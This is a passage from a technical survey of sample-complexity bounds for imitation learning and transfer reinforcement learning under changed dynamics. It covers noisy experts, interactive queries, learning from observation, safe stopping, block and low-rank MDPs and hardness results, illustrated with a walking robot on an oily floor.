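Recordings can contain bad commands because operators make mistakes, or because an engineer may add random commands to a controller to cover more postures. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied recordings in which each command comes from a good expert with probability 1 − η and from a noise distribution otherwise. The learner has to match the good expert, and in their main results it is given η and the noise distribution.

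Learning from recordings alone then takes on the order of

(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log|Π| / ε

episodes, and no method that uses only recordings can do better in the worst case. For twenty steps, the first factor is about 10 when η = 0.1, about 135 when η = 0.2 and about 4 million when η = 0.5. We can see why by counting clean episodes. With η = 0.2, only about 1% of the recordings contain no noise at all, and the others may show postures that the good expert would never reach.

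The exponential factor disappears if the learner can run its own policy and query the noisy expert for a command at each posture it visits. The learner's policy then determines which postures the expert labels, and on the order of H²·log|Π|/(ε²(1 − η)²) episodes are enough. For η = 0.2, noise multiplies this count by about 1.6.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models learning from an imperfect teacher model. Their interactive method did much better than cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when it wasn't, on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems.

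A policy from the simulator is not a noisy expert in this sense, because the model requires the good command to have some probability in every posture. If the change in the floor alters which command is right in some posture, and the old controller always gives the wrong one there, then η is 1 in that posture and no amount of data recovers the good command.

### An expert that answers questions

An expert that can rate commands gives the learner even more. Li considers one that, for any posture and command, returns the reward to expect from giving that command and letting the expert continue. AggreVaTe, an algorithm that Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, uses these answers as follows:

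1. Start with equal weight on every candidate in Π.
2. Draw a candidate according to the weights and run it up to a randomly chosen step.
3. Ask the expert to rate all A commands in the posture the robot has reached.
4. Increase the weight of each candidate according to the rating of the command it would have given there, and return to step 2.

Each answer can be used to score every candidate, just as a labelled posture can. The distribution of postures changes whenever the weights change, but the weighting rule is designed to handle this. Over many rounds, its choices do nearly as well as the best single candidate on the postures that came up. If the expert is in Π, some candidate does as well as the expert in every posture, so the learner's shortfall is small.

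With total reward capped at 1, AggreVaTe comes within ε of the expert after on the order of H²·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes, asking the expert A questions per episode. For a million candidate policies, this is about 670,000 episodes, up to constants. The bound doesn't depend on S or the spanning capacity.

The learner needs access to both the expert and episodes. Without the expert, the lower bounds in terms of spanning capacity apply again. Without episodes, the learner doesn't know which states matter and may have to ask about all SA state-action pairs.

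The result also assumes that the expert is in Π, which is a strong assumption when the expert is a person and Π is a set of neural networks. Li and, before him, Jia and colleagues show that the ratings can be useless without this assumption. In Li's construction, the robot moves down a tree that splits in two at each step. At nearly every end point, the expert can collect the full reward by giving the right final command, which the candidates don't give. The expert therefore rates all the early commands equally, and its ratings don't help the learner find the one path on which a candidate can succeed.

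For any number C up to 2^H, there is a class of this kind with C candidates and spanning capacity C. For this class, the learner needs on the order of C questions or C samples from a generative model, even though the best candidate earns as much as the expert. With twenty steps, C can be about a million.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* seems to disagree. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) contains an algorithm for an expert outside Π and locates the difficulty in computation, with statistically efficient imitation still possible. But Li's bound counts questions and samples, so extra computing time can't get around it. The two claims are compatible if the guarantees allow different errors. Li describes one guarantee for cloning in which the shortfall is at most of order

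(distance from the expert's trajectories to those of the closest candidate) + √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

In the tree, the best candidate earns the same reward as the expert by a different route, so this distance can be close to its maximum, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Few samples are enough to get close to the candidate that behaves most like the expert, but finding the one that earns the most reward can take far more.

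### Seeing the postures but not the commands

Adapt-to-Learn has no recorded commands or ratings for the new floor. It has a target state for the robot and must find the command that reaches it. This resembles imitation from observation alone, in which the learner sees only the states an expert passes through.

*MobILE* (2021) proves that this problem is strictly harder than imitation with recorded commands, with an exponential gap in sample complexity. The robot with 1,000 commands shows how such a gap arises. If the expert's command is recorded, the learner needs only one demonstration. Even if the expert is noisy, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of commands. A learner that sees only the right posture has to try the commands one after another.

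The sample complexity need not depend on the number of states, though. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm called FAIL whose sample complexity is polynomial in the relevant parameters and independent of the number of distinct observations. FAIL learns a separate policy for each step, choosing each one so that a given set of test functions can't easily distinguish the resulting observations from the expert's.

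FAIL comes closest to what Joshi and Chowdhary set out to prove, since its guarantee for a learner that copies motion does not depend on S. However, FAIL assumes that the expert's observations come from the environment in which the learner acts. In a transfer problem they come from the simulator, and the same motion may be impossible on the new floor.

### Stopping where the demonstrations run out

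A cloned policy gives no warning when the dynamics change. A robot trained to imitate an operator on dry floor issues a command in every posture, including the deep forward leans that occur only on oil and are missing from the recordings. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) instead let the learner stop mid-episode, and they prove guarantees that hold however much the dynamics have changed.

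The learner has two datasets from the same expert. The source data include the expert's actions, while the target data include only the states. The learner must rarely stop in the source. In the target, its performance must not fall far below the expert's over the steps before it stops.

For deterministic policies, the algorithm, SeqRejectron, has four steps:

1. Keep every candidate that agrees with all the source recordings.
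2. Pick any one of these as the policy to run.
3. Use the target recordings to choose a small group of the other surviving candidates as validators.
4. Run the chosen policy, and stop as soon as any validator would give a different command.

The expert is one of the surviving candidates, but the learner doesn't know which one. Using all the survivors as validators would be safe but would stop the robot far too often. A small group is enough. If we draw K + 1 survivors at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry any given one disagrees with the chosen policy before all the others do with probability at most 1/(K + 1). Otherwise, at least one of the other K stops the robot in time. A game-theoretic argument extends this from a random survivor to every survivor, including the expert. The size of the group depends on the accuracy required but not on S, A, H or |Π|.

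With n recordings from each environment, the probability of stopping in the source and the loss in the target (for a total reward range of 1) are both of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. Goel and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate. With their constants, reaching an error of 0.1 with a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05 takes about 2.1 million recordings from each environment, compared with 168 for cloning without a change in dynamics.

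For randomised policies, the robot stops when the small differences between its command probabilities and a validator's add up to a fixed limit. The guarantee is weaker here. The error shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of source recordings, so reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ recordings, while the known lower bound for learners that return a policy from Π is of order 1/ε³.

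Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on five simulated tasks, with 30 source recordings per task. An expert trained in both environments took over after the robot stopped. The table shows how much of the gap between the cloned policy and the expert this closed.

| Task | What changed in the target | Share of the gap recovered | Episodes stopped in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Mass up by 40% | 99.8% | 2.4% |
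| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The method did worse when the change didn't lead to unfamiliar states. With milder changes to the walker (60% torque, or wind), it recovered only 11–14% of the gap. After a single shove at the start of an episode it recovered nothing, because the later states looked like those in the source. Choosing validators with the game also mattered less than the theory suggests. It clearly beat choosing a random group of the same size only on the pendulum.

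The guarantee does not limit how often the robot stops in the target. If the expert passes through entirely different states there, the robot may stop in nearly every episode and still meet the guarantee. The method also needs recordings of an expert on the new floor before the robot goes there. The robot is always compared with that expert, so if the expert is the old controller and it falls on oil, a robot that falls in the same way counts as performing equally well.

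### What more demonstrations cannot correct

The shortfall of an imitating robot on the new floor has two parts:

V* − V(learned policy) = [V* − V(perfect copy)] + [V(perfect copy) − V(learned policy)],

where all the values are for the target and V* is the best achievable. The second bracket is estimation error, and the bounds in terms of log|Π| show how data reduce it. The first is bias. It depends on whom the robot copies and stays the same however many episodes the learner records.

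In the posture discussed earlier, a normal step leads to 12 more upright steps on oil and a wide one to 16, although the simulator favours the normal step. If every episode begins there, a perfect copy of the old controller's commands loses four steps out of twenty, or 0.2 on the scale used here. A learner that clones the controller from 168 recordings has a total shortfall of at most 0.3. With ten times as many recordings, the estimation error is at most 0.01 and the total at most 0.21, which is still about twice the allowed loss of 0.1. The engineer doesn't need recordings to copy the old controller, since it is already there to run, and its whole shortfall is bias.

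Copying states instead of commands has a bias of its own. Viano and colleagues studied a learner that observes exactly how often an expert visits each state, so that it has no estimation error, and that looks for a policy with the same visits under its own dynamics. They compared an expert who acts under the learner's dynamics with one who acts under different dynamics. With rewards between −1 and 1, the difference in the learner's value is at most

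γ · d / (1 − γ)²,

where d is the largest shift in the next-state distribution at any pair, on a scale twice as large as total variation distance. The bound is tight. For an effective horizon of 20 steps and d = 0.01, it is 3.8 steps. It grows with the square of the effective horizon, as the simulation lemma does.

Sometimes no policy produces the same visits, and Viano and colleagues give an exact condition for when one does. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) describes a consequence for methods that train a second network to distinguish the expert's transitions from the learner's. If the new dynamics make the expert's transitions impossible, that network can tell the two apart perfectly, and the learner no longer gets a useful reward from it. The paper proposes that the learner aim for a state that it can reach in one step and that is close to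 the expert's next state. Adapt-to-Learn's reward for landing near the simulated posture has a similar effect.

In Adapt-to-Learn, lowering the weight β can reduce this bias but requires more exploration. Suppose the tracking reward is 1 for each step on which the robot lands in the simulated posture, and taking the wide step forfeits this reward on six steps. The learner then gains 4(1 − β) in task reward and loses 6β in tracking reward, so it prefers the wide step only if β is below 0.4. If β is above 0.4, the learner keeps the normal step even with unlimited data, and if β is below 0.4, it still has to try the wide step on the oil to learn that it is better.

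## What replaces the count when states are too many?

The walking robot has 10,000 postures because we divided each of its four quantities into ten bins. With a hundred bins each, it has 100 million postures, and SA/ε² rises from 10 million episodes to 100 billion. Real joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so the number of states is infinite and the tabular bounds give no finite sample size.

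Controllers trained in simulators still transfer successfully to such machines. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that cross rough terrain, robot arms that assemble parts, and racing drones that beat human champions. Theory can explain part of this success by replacing SA with a number that measures the environment's structure. The learner must first know something about that structure, and in a transfer problem the source is an obvious place to learn it.

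### Patches of similar postures

If two postures are close and the same command has similar effects in both, a learner can pool their data, so the number of samples it needs depends on the number of patches instead of S. The number of patches is the covering number that replaced SA in the bound for COMRLI. The covering number at radius r is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain every state (or every state-action pair). Kakade, Kearns and Langford applied this idea to exploration in 2003.

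Each of the robot's four quantities can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. With ten bins per quantity, every posture then lies within 0.05 of the centre of its patch in each quantity. If the best achievable value never changes by more than the largest change in any quantity, treating a patch as one state misjudges the value by at most 0.05. Halving that error takes twenty bins per quantity, or 160,000 patches. Halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 64, because the number of patches grows 16-fold and 1/ε² grows fourfold. The errors can also add up over an episode, which requires even smaller patches.

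Dividing the states into patches makes a continuous problem finite, but the number of patches grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has twelve angles and twelve speeds, and ten bins for each give 10²⁴ patches. The dynamics also stop being smooth at contact, because a tiny difference in posture can determine whether a foot sticks, slips or leaves the ground. Aljalbout and colleagues list contact among the main things simulators get wrong.

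Neural networks can avoid some of this growth if the value function has a simpler form than its number of inputs suggests. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, assume that it is built from nested functions that each take few inputs. ("Non-stationary" here means that the dynamics vary by step.) Let g be the smallest ratio, among these functions, of smoothness (roughly the number of derivatives) to number of inputs. With n trajectories, the squared error shrinks as n^(−2g/(2g+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For functions with two derivatives, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much data if one function mixes all 24 quantities (g = 1/12), but eight times as much if each function has two inputs (g = 1).

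The method combines many recorded trajectories from the source with a few from the target. It works backwards from the last step, fitting a network at each step to the reward plus the best estimated future value. It multiplies the future value in each source sample by the ratio of the target's probability for that transition to the source's. Without this correction, pooling the two datasets would give wrong answers, because next postures in the source data occur with the source's probabilities, not the target's.

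For example, if a command makes the robot slip with probability 0.1 in the simulator and 0.4 on the new floor, slips get a weight of 4 and normal steps a weight of 2/3. If the robot stays upright for 2 more steps after a slip and 12 after a normal step, the weighted average over the simulator data is 8 steps, which is correct for the new floor, while the unweighted average is 11.

The method has to estimate the ratio from target data. It beats learning from the target alone when source data are plentiful, the rewards differ in a simple way, and the ratio or the transition probabilities behind it are smoother than the value function. The number of states doesn't appear in the error bound, but a factor exponential in the horizon does. With ten commands, twenty steps and no discounting, this factor is above 10²⁴. Chai and colleagues leave removing it to future work.

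They tested the method on a problem with two decisions, using 10,000 source trajectories and between 100 and 1,000 target trajectories. Transfer increased reward both there and in a simulation of sepsis treatment. However, the source and target in the two-decision problem differed only in one reward coefficient, so that result does not show whether transfer helps when the dynamics change.

### A few hidden states behind many images

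A camera multiplies the number of states without making the task harder. For example, a robot with four commands might work in a building with 50 rooms. Each room can produce a million different images because of differences in light and sensor noise. There are 200 million state-action pairs if each image is a state, but only 200 if each room is.

A block MDP describes this situation. A small number of hidden states generate the observations, and no observation can come from two hidden states. Each image therefore determines the room, but the learner doesn't know the decoder, the rule that maps images to rooms. Algorithms for block MDPs need a number of episodes that is polynomial in the number of hidden states and doesn't depend on the number of images.

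With a suitable source, even the number of hidden states can disappear. Liu, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provably sample-efficient RL with side information about latent dynamics*, give the learner an "abstract simulator", such as a floor plan. It shows which room each command leads to but not what the rooms look like. The real building follows the plan except that, with probability at most η < 1/2, some other command takes effect instead of the one the robot gave. Their algorithm, TASID, works as follows:

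1. Use the floor plan to compute a robust policy, which has the highest value if the worst possible replacements happen with probability η at every step.
2. For each step of the episode in turn, run the policy learned so far up to that step, give a random command, and record the images before and after it.
3. Fit a model that predicts the command from the two images. Because the commands were random and replacements happen less than half of the time, the likeliest command is the one that actually took effect.
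4. Replay the inferred commands on the floor plan to find the current room, and give the robust policy's command for that room.

With rewards of up to 1 per step, TASID needs of order

H³A³ · log(|F|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

episodes, where F is the set of candidate prediction models. For the walking robot's H = 20 and A = 10, a million candidate models, η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a loss of two steps, this is about 105 million episodes, ignoring constants. The tabular formula for dynamics that vary by step gives 200 million. If we describe the posture with a fifth quantity, the tabular figure rises to 2 billion and the figure for TASID stays the same.

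The lower bounds from earlier sections don't apply to TASID because its goal and assumptions are different. Its goal is to come within ε of the robust policy's value, which may be well below the best policy's. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best final state is worth 10, but the robust policy aims for one worth 9.5 because replaced commands do less damage on the way there. TASID also assumes that the real dynamics stay close to the plan and that a replaced command can only lead where some command leads in the simulator. It therefore doesn't cover a floor that slides the robot into a posture no simulated command produces.

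*Learning to Undo* (Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang, 2026) studies the case where the source and target have identical dynamics but different observations, for example because the new robot measures positions in another frame of reference. Its method, LUMOS, runs the same fixed sequences of commands in both environments and looks for a map that makes the target's observations match the source's in their averages and spread. It then applies the old policy to the translated observations, and needs no rewards from the target.

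If the map is linear, each step of the sequence gives one equation between the average source features and the average target features, and least squares recovers the map from enough steps. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this takes fewer target samples than learning from scratch if the source's optimal values are also linear in its features. The method assumes that only the sensors differ, so a change in friction would make the fitted map wrong. The averages would then differ for physical reasons, but the method would fit the map as if the sensors had caused the difference.

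### Features that carry over

Block MDPs are a special case of low-rank MDPs. An MDP has rank d if its transition probabilities factor as

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)·μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)·μ_d(s′),

where φ(s, a) is a list of d features of the state-action pair and μ(s′) is a list of d numbers for the next state.

For example, suppose every command ends in a steady step, a slip or a stumble, and each outcome has its own distribution of next postures. If the outcomes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a certain posture follows them with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0, its overall probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.017. The rank is 3 however many postures there are. But this is a strong restriction, because the current posture and command can influence the next posture only through the probabilities of the three outcomes.

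A learner that knows the features φ can estimate a few weights by regression instead of filling in a table. If it doesn't know φ, it can learn the features in source environments and keep them fixed in the target. *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Song and colleagues, 2022) does this with an algorithm called REPTRANSFER. The algorithm first finds exploratory policies in each source, then fits one set of features to the pooled source data, and then runs an optimistic linear method in the target.

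The cost in the target is close to that of a learner that knew the true features from the start. *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (2024) gives the total shortfall over T target episodes for an algorithm of this kind as ᾱH²d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms. The coefficient ᾱ measures how far the target departs from the sources, and it is 1 when the target is a mixture of them. Dividing by T and solving for the accuracy gives

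ᾱ²H⁴d³ / ε²

episodes, without S or A. For d = 3, ᾱ = 1, H = 20 and ε = 2 steps, that is about 1.1 million, compared with 200 million for the tabular learner. The dependence on d is steep, though. A block MDP with 50 rooms and four commands has rank up to 200, and the formula then gives 320 billion episodes. Treating each of the 50 million images as a separate state gives 400 billion, so here the structure hardly helps this bound.

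Agarwal and colleagues also require that all environments share φ, and that any next state reachable from a state-action pair in the target be reachable from the same pair in at least one source. So in the building, the target's wall colours and lighting must resemble those of some source.

Changes in friction can easily violate this condition. Suppose a command lands the robot in one bin on a simulated floor and two bins further on a more slippery simulated floor. On a real floor with friction in between, the robot lands in the middle bin, which neither simulator reaches from that posture with that command. Mixing the two simulators doesn't help, because the mixture still lands only in the two outer bins. Random variation in the landing posture would reduce the problem, although ᾱ could then be large.

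The learner also needs generative access to the sources, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is necessary without stronger assumptions. For example, one source might be a building with red walls and another a building with blue walls. A learner could encode the rooms in one order for red images and in another for blue ones, and each code would fit its own source perfectly, but the codes would conflict in a target with both colours. Generative access lets the learner take a state from one source and sample what would follow it in another, so it has to use one consistent code. This access is reasonable to assume when the sources are simulators. In tests on a difficult exploration problem with rich observations, REPTRANSFER needed about a tenth of the target samples that a leading block-MDP algorithm needed from scratch.

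*The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* proves that a learner needs of order α² source samples before transfer can help, where α again measures how hard it is to relate the target to the sources. With fewer samples, the learner can't distinguish two problems whose correct target features have nothing in common. At α = 1,000 this is about a million samples, which a simulator can produce in seconds but a second robot would take much longer to collect. *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* (2024) covers the case where all the source data were recorded in advance, and its method also plans in the target from a small recorded dataset.

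### Data that could cover every policy

Coverability measures how well the best possible dataset could cover the state-action pairs that all policies in Π visit, and it needs no features or distances. Concentrability, which appeared with warm starts, instead measures how well a given dataset covers the pairs that a good policy visits. Li defines coverability as the smallest C such that, at each step, some distribution over state-action pairs gives every pair at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in Π gives it.

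It has an equivalent form that is easier to calculate. For each state-action pair at a given step, we find the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches it. We add these probabilities over all pairs, and the largest sum over the steps is the value. The table gives this value for the class of all policies.

| Environment | State-action pairs | Coverability |
|---|---|---|
| One step, 10,000 equally likely postures, ten commands | 100,000 | 10 |
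| The tree with 9,000 leaves and ten commands at each | about 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 50 rooms, a million equally likely images each, four commands | 200 million | at most 200 |

In the one-step problem, no policy can make a posture more likely than 1 in 10,000, so the sum is 10,000 × 10 × 1/10,000 = 10. In the tree, each leaf-action pair has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so each pair adds 1 to the sum. The robot in the building can choose its room but not the image it sees there, so each image counts for at most a millionth.

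Spanning capacity is the worst case of coverability over all environments, so a particular environment can have much smaller coverability. Li proves that small coverability doesn't guarantee that a learner needs few samples if it knows only a policy class. He constructs a class of 2^H policies and a family of environments with two actions and coverability 2. In this family, any deterministic learner that returns a policy from the class needs a number of samples exponential in H to come within 1/8 of the best, even with a generative model.

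These lower bounds use block MDPs with so many observations that the learner almost never sees the same one twice. The learner can't tell which observations come from the same latent state, and knowing the policy class doesn't help.

Li notes, citing earlier work, that value-based learners can exploit coverability. They choose from a class of candidate value functions instead of policies, and one recorded transition can test every candidate. A candidate's prediction before the step should equal, on average, the reward plus its best prediction after the step, whichever policy chose the command. If a candidate passes this test on all the data so far but still overestimates the return, running its policy must lead to state-command pairs that are rare in the data, and coverability limits how often that can happen.

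In exchange, the learner needs a class of candidate value functions that contains the true one, and most of the guarantees also require Bellman completeness. A class is Bellman complete if, for every candidate in it, the expected sum of the reward and the candidate's highest predicted value at the next state is also a function in the class. Li points out that adding a single function to a complete class can make it incomplete.

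An engineer could build a class of value functions by solving simulators with different frictions, much as the known-task methods build a list of models. The class might well contain a good approximation of the optimal value function for the new floor. Completeness is harder to ensure, because the class must also approximate the Bellman backup of every function in it under the new floor's dynamics.

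Li also finds a positive result for policy learners that have stronger access to the environment. In a block MDP, if a learner can return to states it has visited and can also start from a well-spread distribution of states, the number of samples it needs depends on how well that distribution covers the possible next states. A simulator could suggest such a distribution, but someone would still have to place the real robot in those postures.

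### Similar environments that are hard together

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) showed in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that some of this structure is necessary even when the environments are similar and each is easy to solve. Their learner can draw as many environments as it likes from a fixed distribution, and only its queries to each environment's generative model count toward the sample complexity.

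The environments share their states, actions and rewards, and their transition probabilities differ by a total variation distance of order 1/H. One policy is optimal from the start state in all of them. Each environment also has an optimal linear policy, which a simple search finds in a polynomial number of queries. Yet to find a policy whose average value over the environments is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's, any learner needs of order

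min{A^H, 2^d}

queries, where d is the number of features that describe a state-action pair.

The construction starts from a tree with about A^H routes. Solving one environment gives a route that is good there but not necessarily in the others. The small differences between environments are enough to hide the route that is good in all of them, so the learner has to try routes one after another. With ten commands, twenty steps and 100 features, this takes on the order of 10²⁰ queries, which would take about six million years at the simulation speed Naik and colleagues reported for their four-legged robot.

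These queries happen during training, so in a transfer problem most of them would be source samples. But Malik and colleagues prove the same bound for a learner that trains on many environments to adapt faster to a new one. If training lets it solve the new environment substantially faster than starting from scratch, that training must have taken an exponential number of queries. Learning a feature map that makes this generalisation efficient is just as hard in the worst case, even though a suitable map exists.

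When total reward is capped at 1 and the dynamics shift by far less than 1/H at every state-action pair, any policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them, so the problem is trivial. Once the shift is about 1/H, the simulation lemma is no longer useful, because its bound on the change in a policy's value is as large as the whole reward.

Malik and colleagues also give a sufficient condition: the shared policy must be near-optimal from every state, including states it never visits. The learner can then build the policy one command at a time. At each step, it samples environments, tries every command in each, uses a solver to find the best value from the resulting state, and keeps the command with the highest average. For H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 360,000 environments per step. The proof requires all environments to have the same deterministic transitions,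 so only the rewards may vary, and the result doesn't cover a change of floor. Malik and colleagues call the setting a toy one.

### What experiments with changed dynamics can measure

Researchers usually evaluate transfer methods by giving each one the same amount of target data and comparing the rewards, but that amount varies widely between studies. *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes only a few trajectories, which cover a narrow part of the target, and keeps the policy trained in the simulator close to those trajectories. Chai and colleagues used up to 1,000 trajectories, and Liu and colleagues allowed up to 500,000 episodes.

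Experiments can show how loose a bound is. Liu and colleagues tested TASID on combination locks with ten commands, most of which lead to bad states. With a horizon of 40 steps, TASID reached at least 95% of the robust policy's value using 100,000 episodes. The theorem's formula gives more than 200 million for that accuracy, even without its logarithm and constant. A standard algorithm trained on randomized simulators solved only the five-step lock. With an exploration bonus instead of the simulators, the same algorithm solved locks of up to 20 steps.

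Benchmark experiments can't confirm a worst-case bound, because a benchmark contains only a few hand-picked environments. They also rarely measure ε, the gap between a policy's performance and the optimum. In a physics simulator nobody knows the best achievable reward, so scores show only which of two learners did better.

*ODRL*, which describes itself as the first benchmark for learning under changed dynamics, also mostly transfers policies from one simulation to another and changes one thing at a time, a limit its creators acknowledge. On a real robot, several changes happen together. Aljalbout and colleagues mention that a battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the available torque just when the robot accelerates hardest, while joints wear and surfaces vary.

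Testing how sample complexity depends on the number of states requires increasing that number without changing the task. Mahajan and colleagues did this by making the observations ten times larger, with readings that the learner had to combine. The task became much harder for a learner starting from scratch, while LUMOS often reached near-optimal reward with about a tenth as many target samples. The source and target had identical dynamics in these tests, so an experiment that enlarged the observations and also changed the friction would be closer to the problem of a walking robot on an oily floor.
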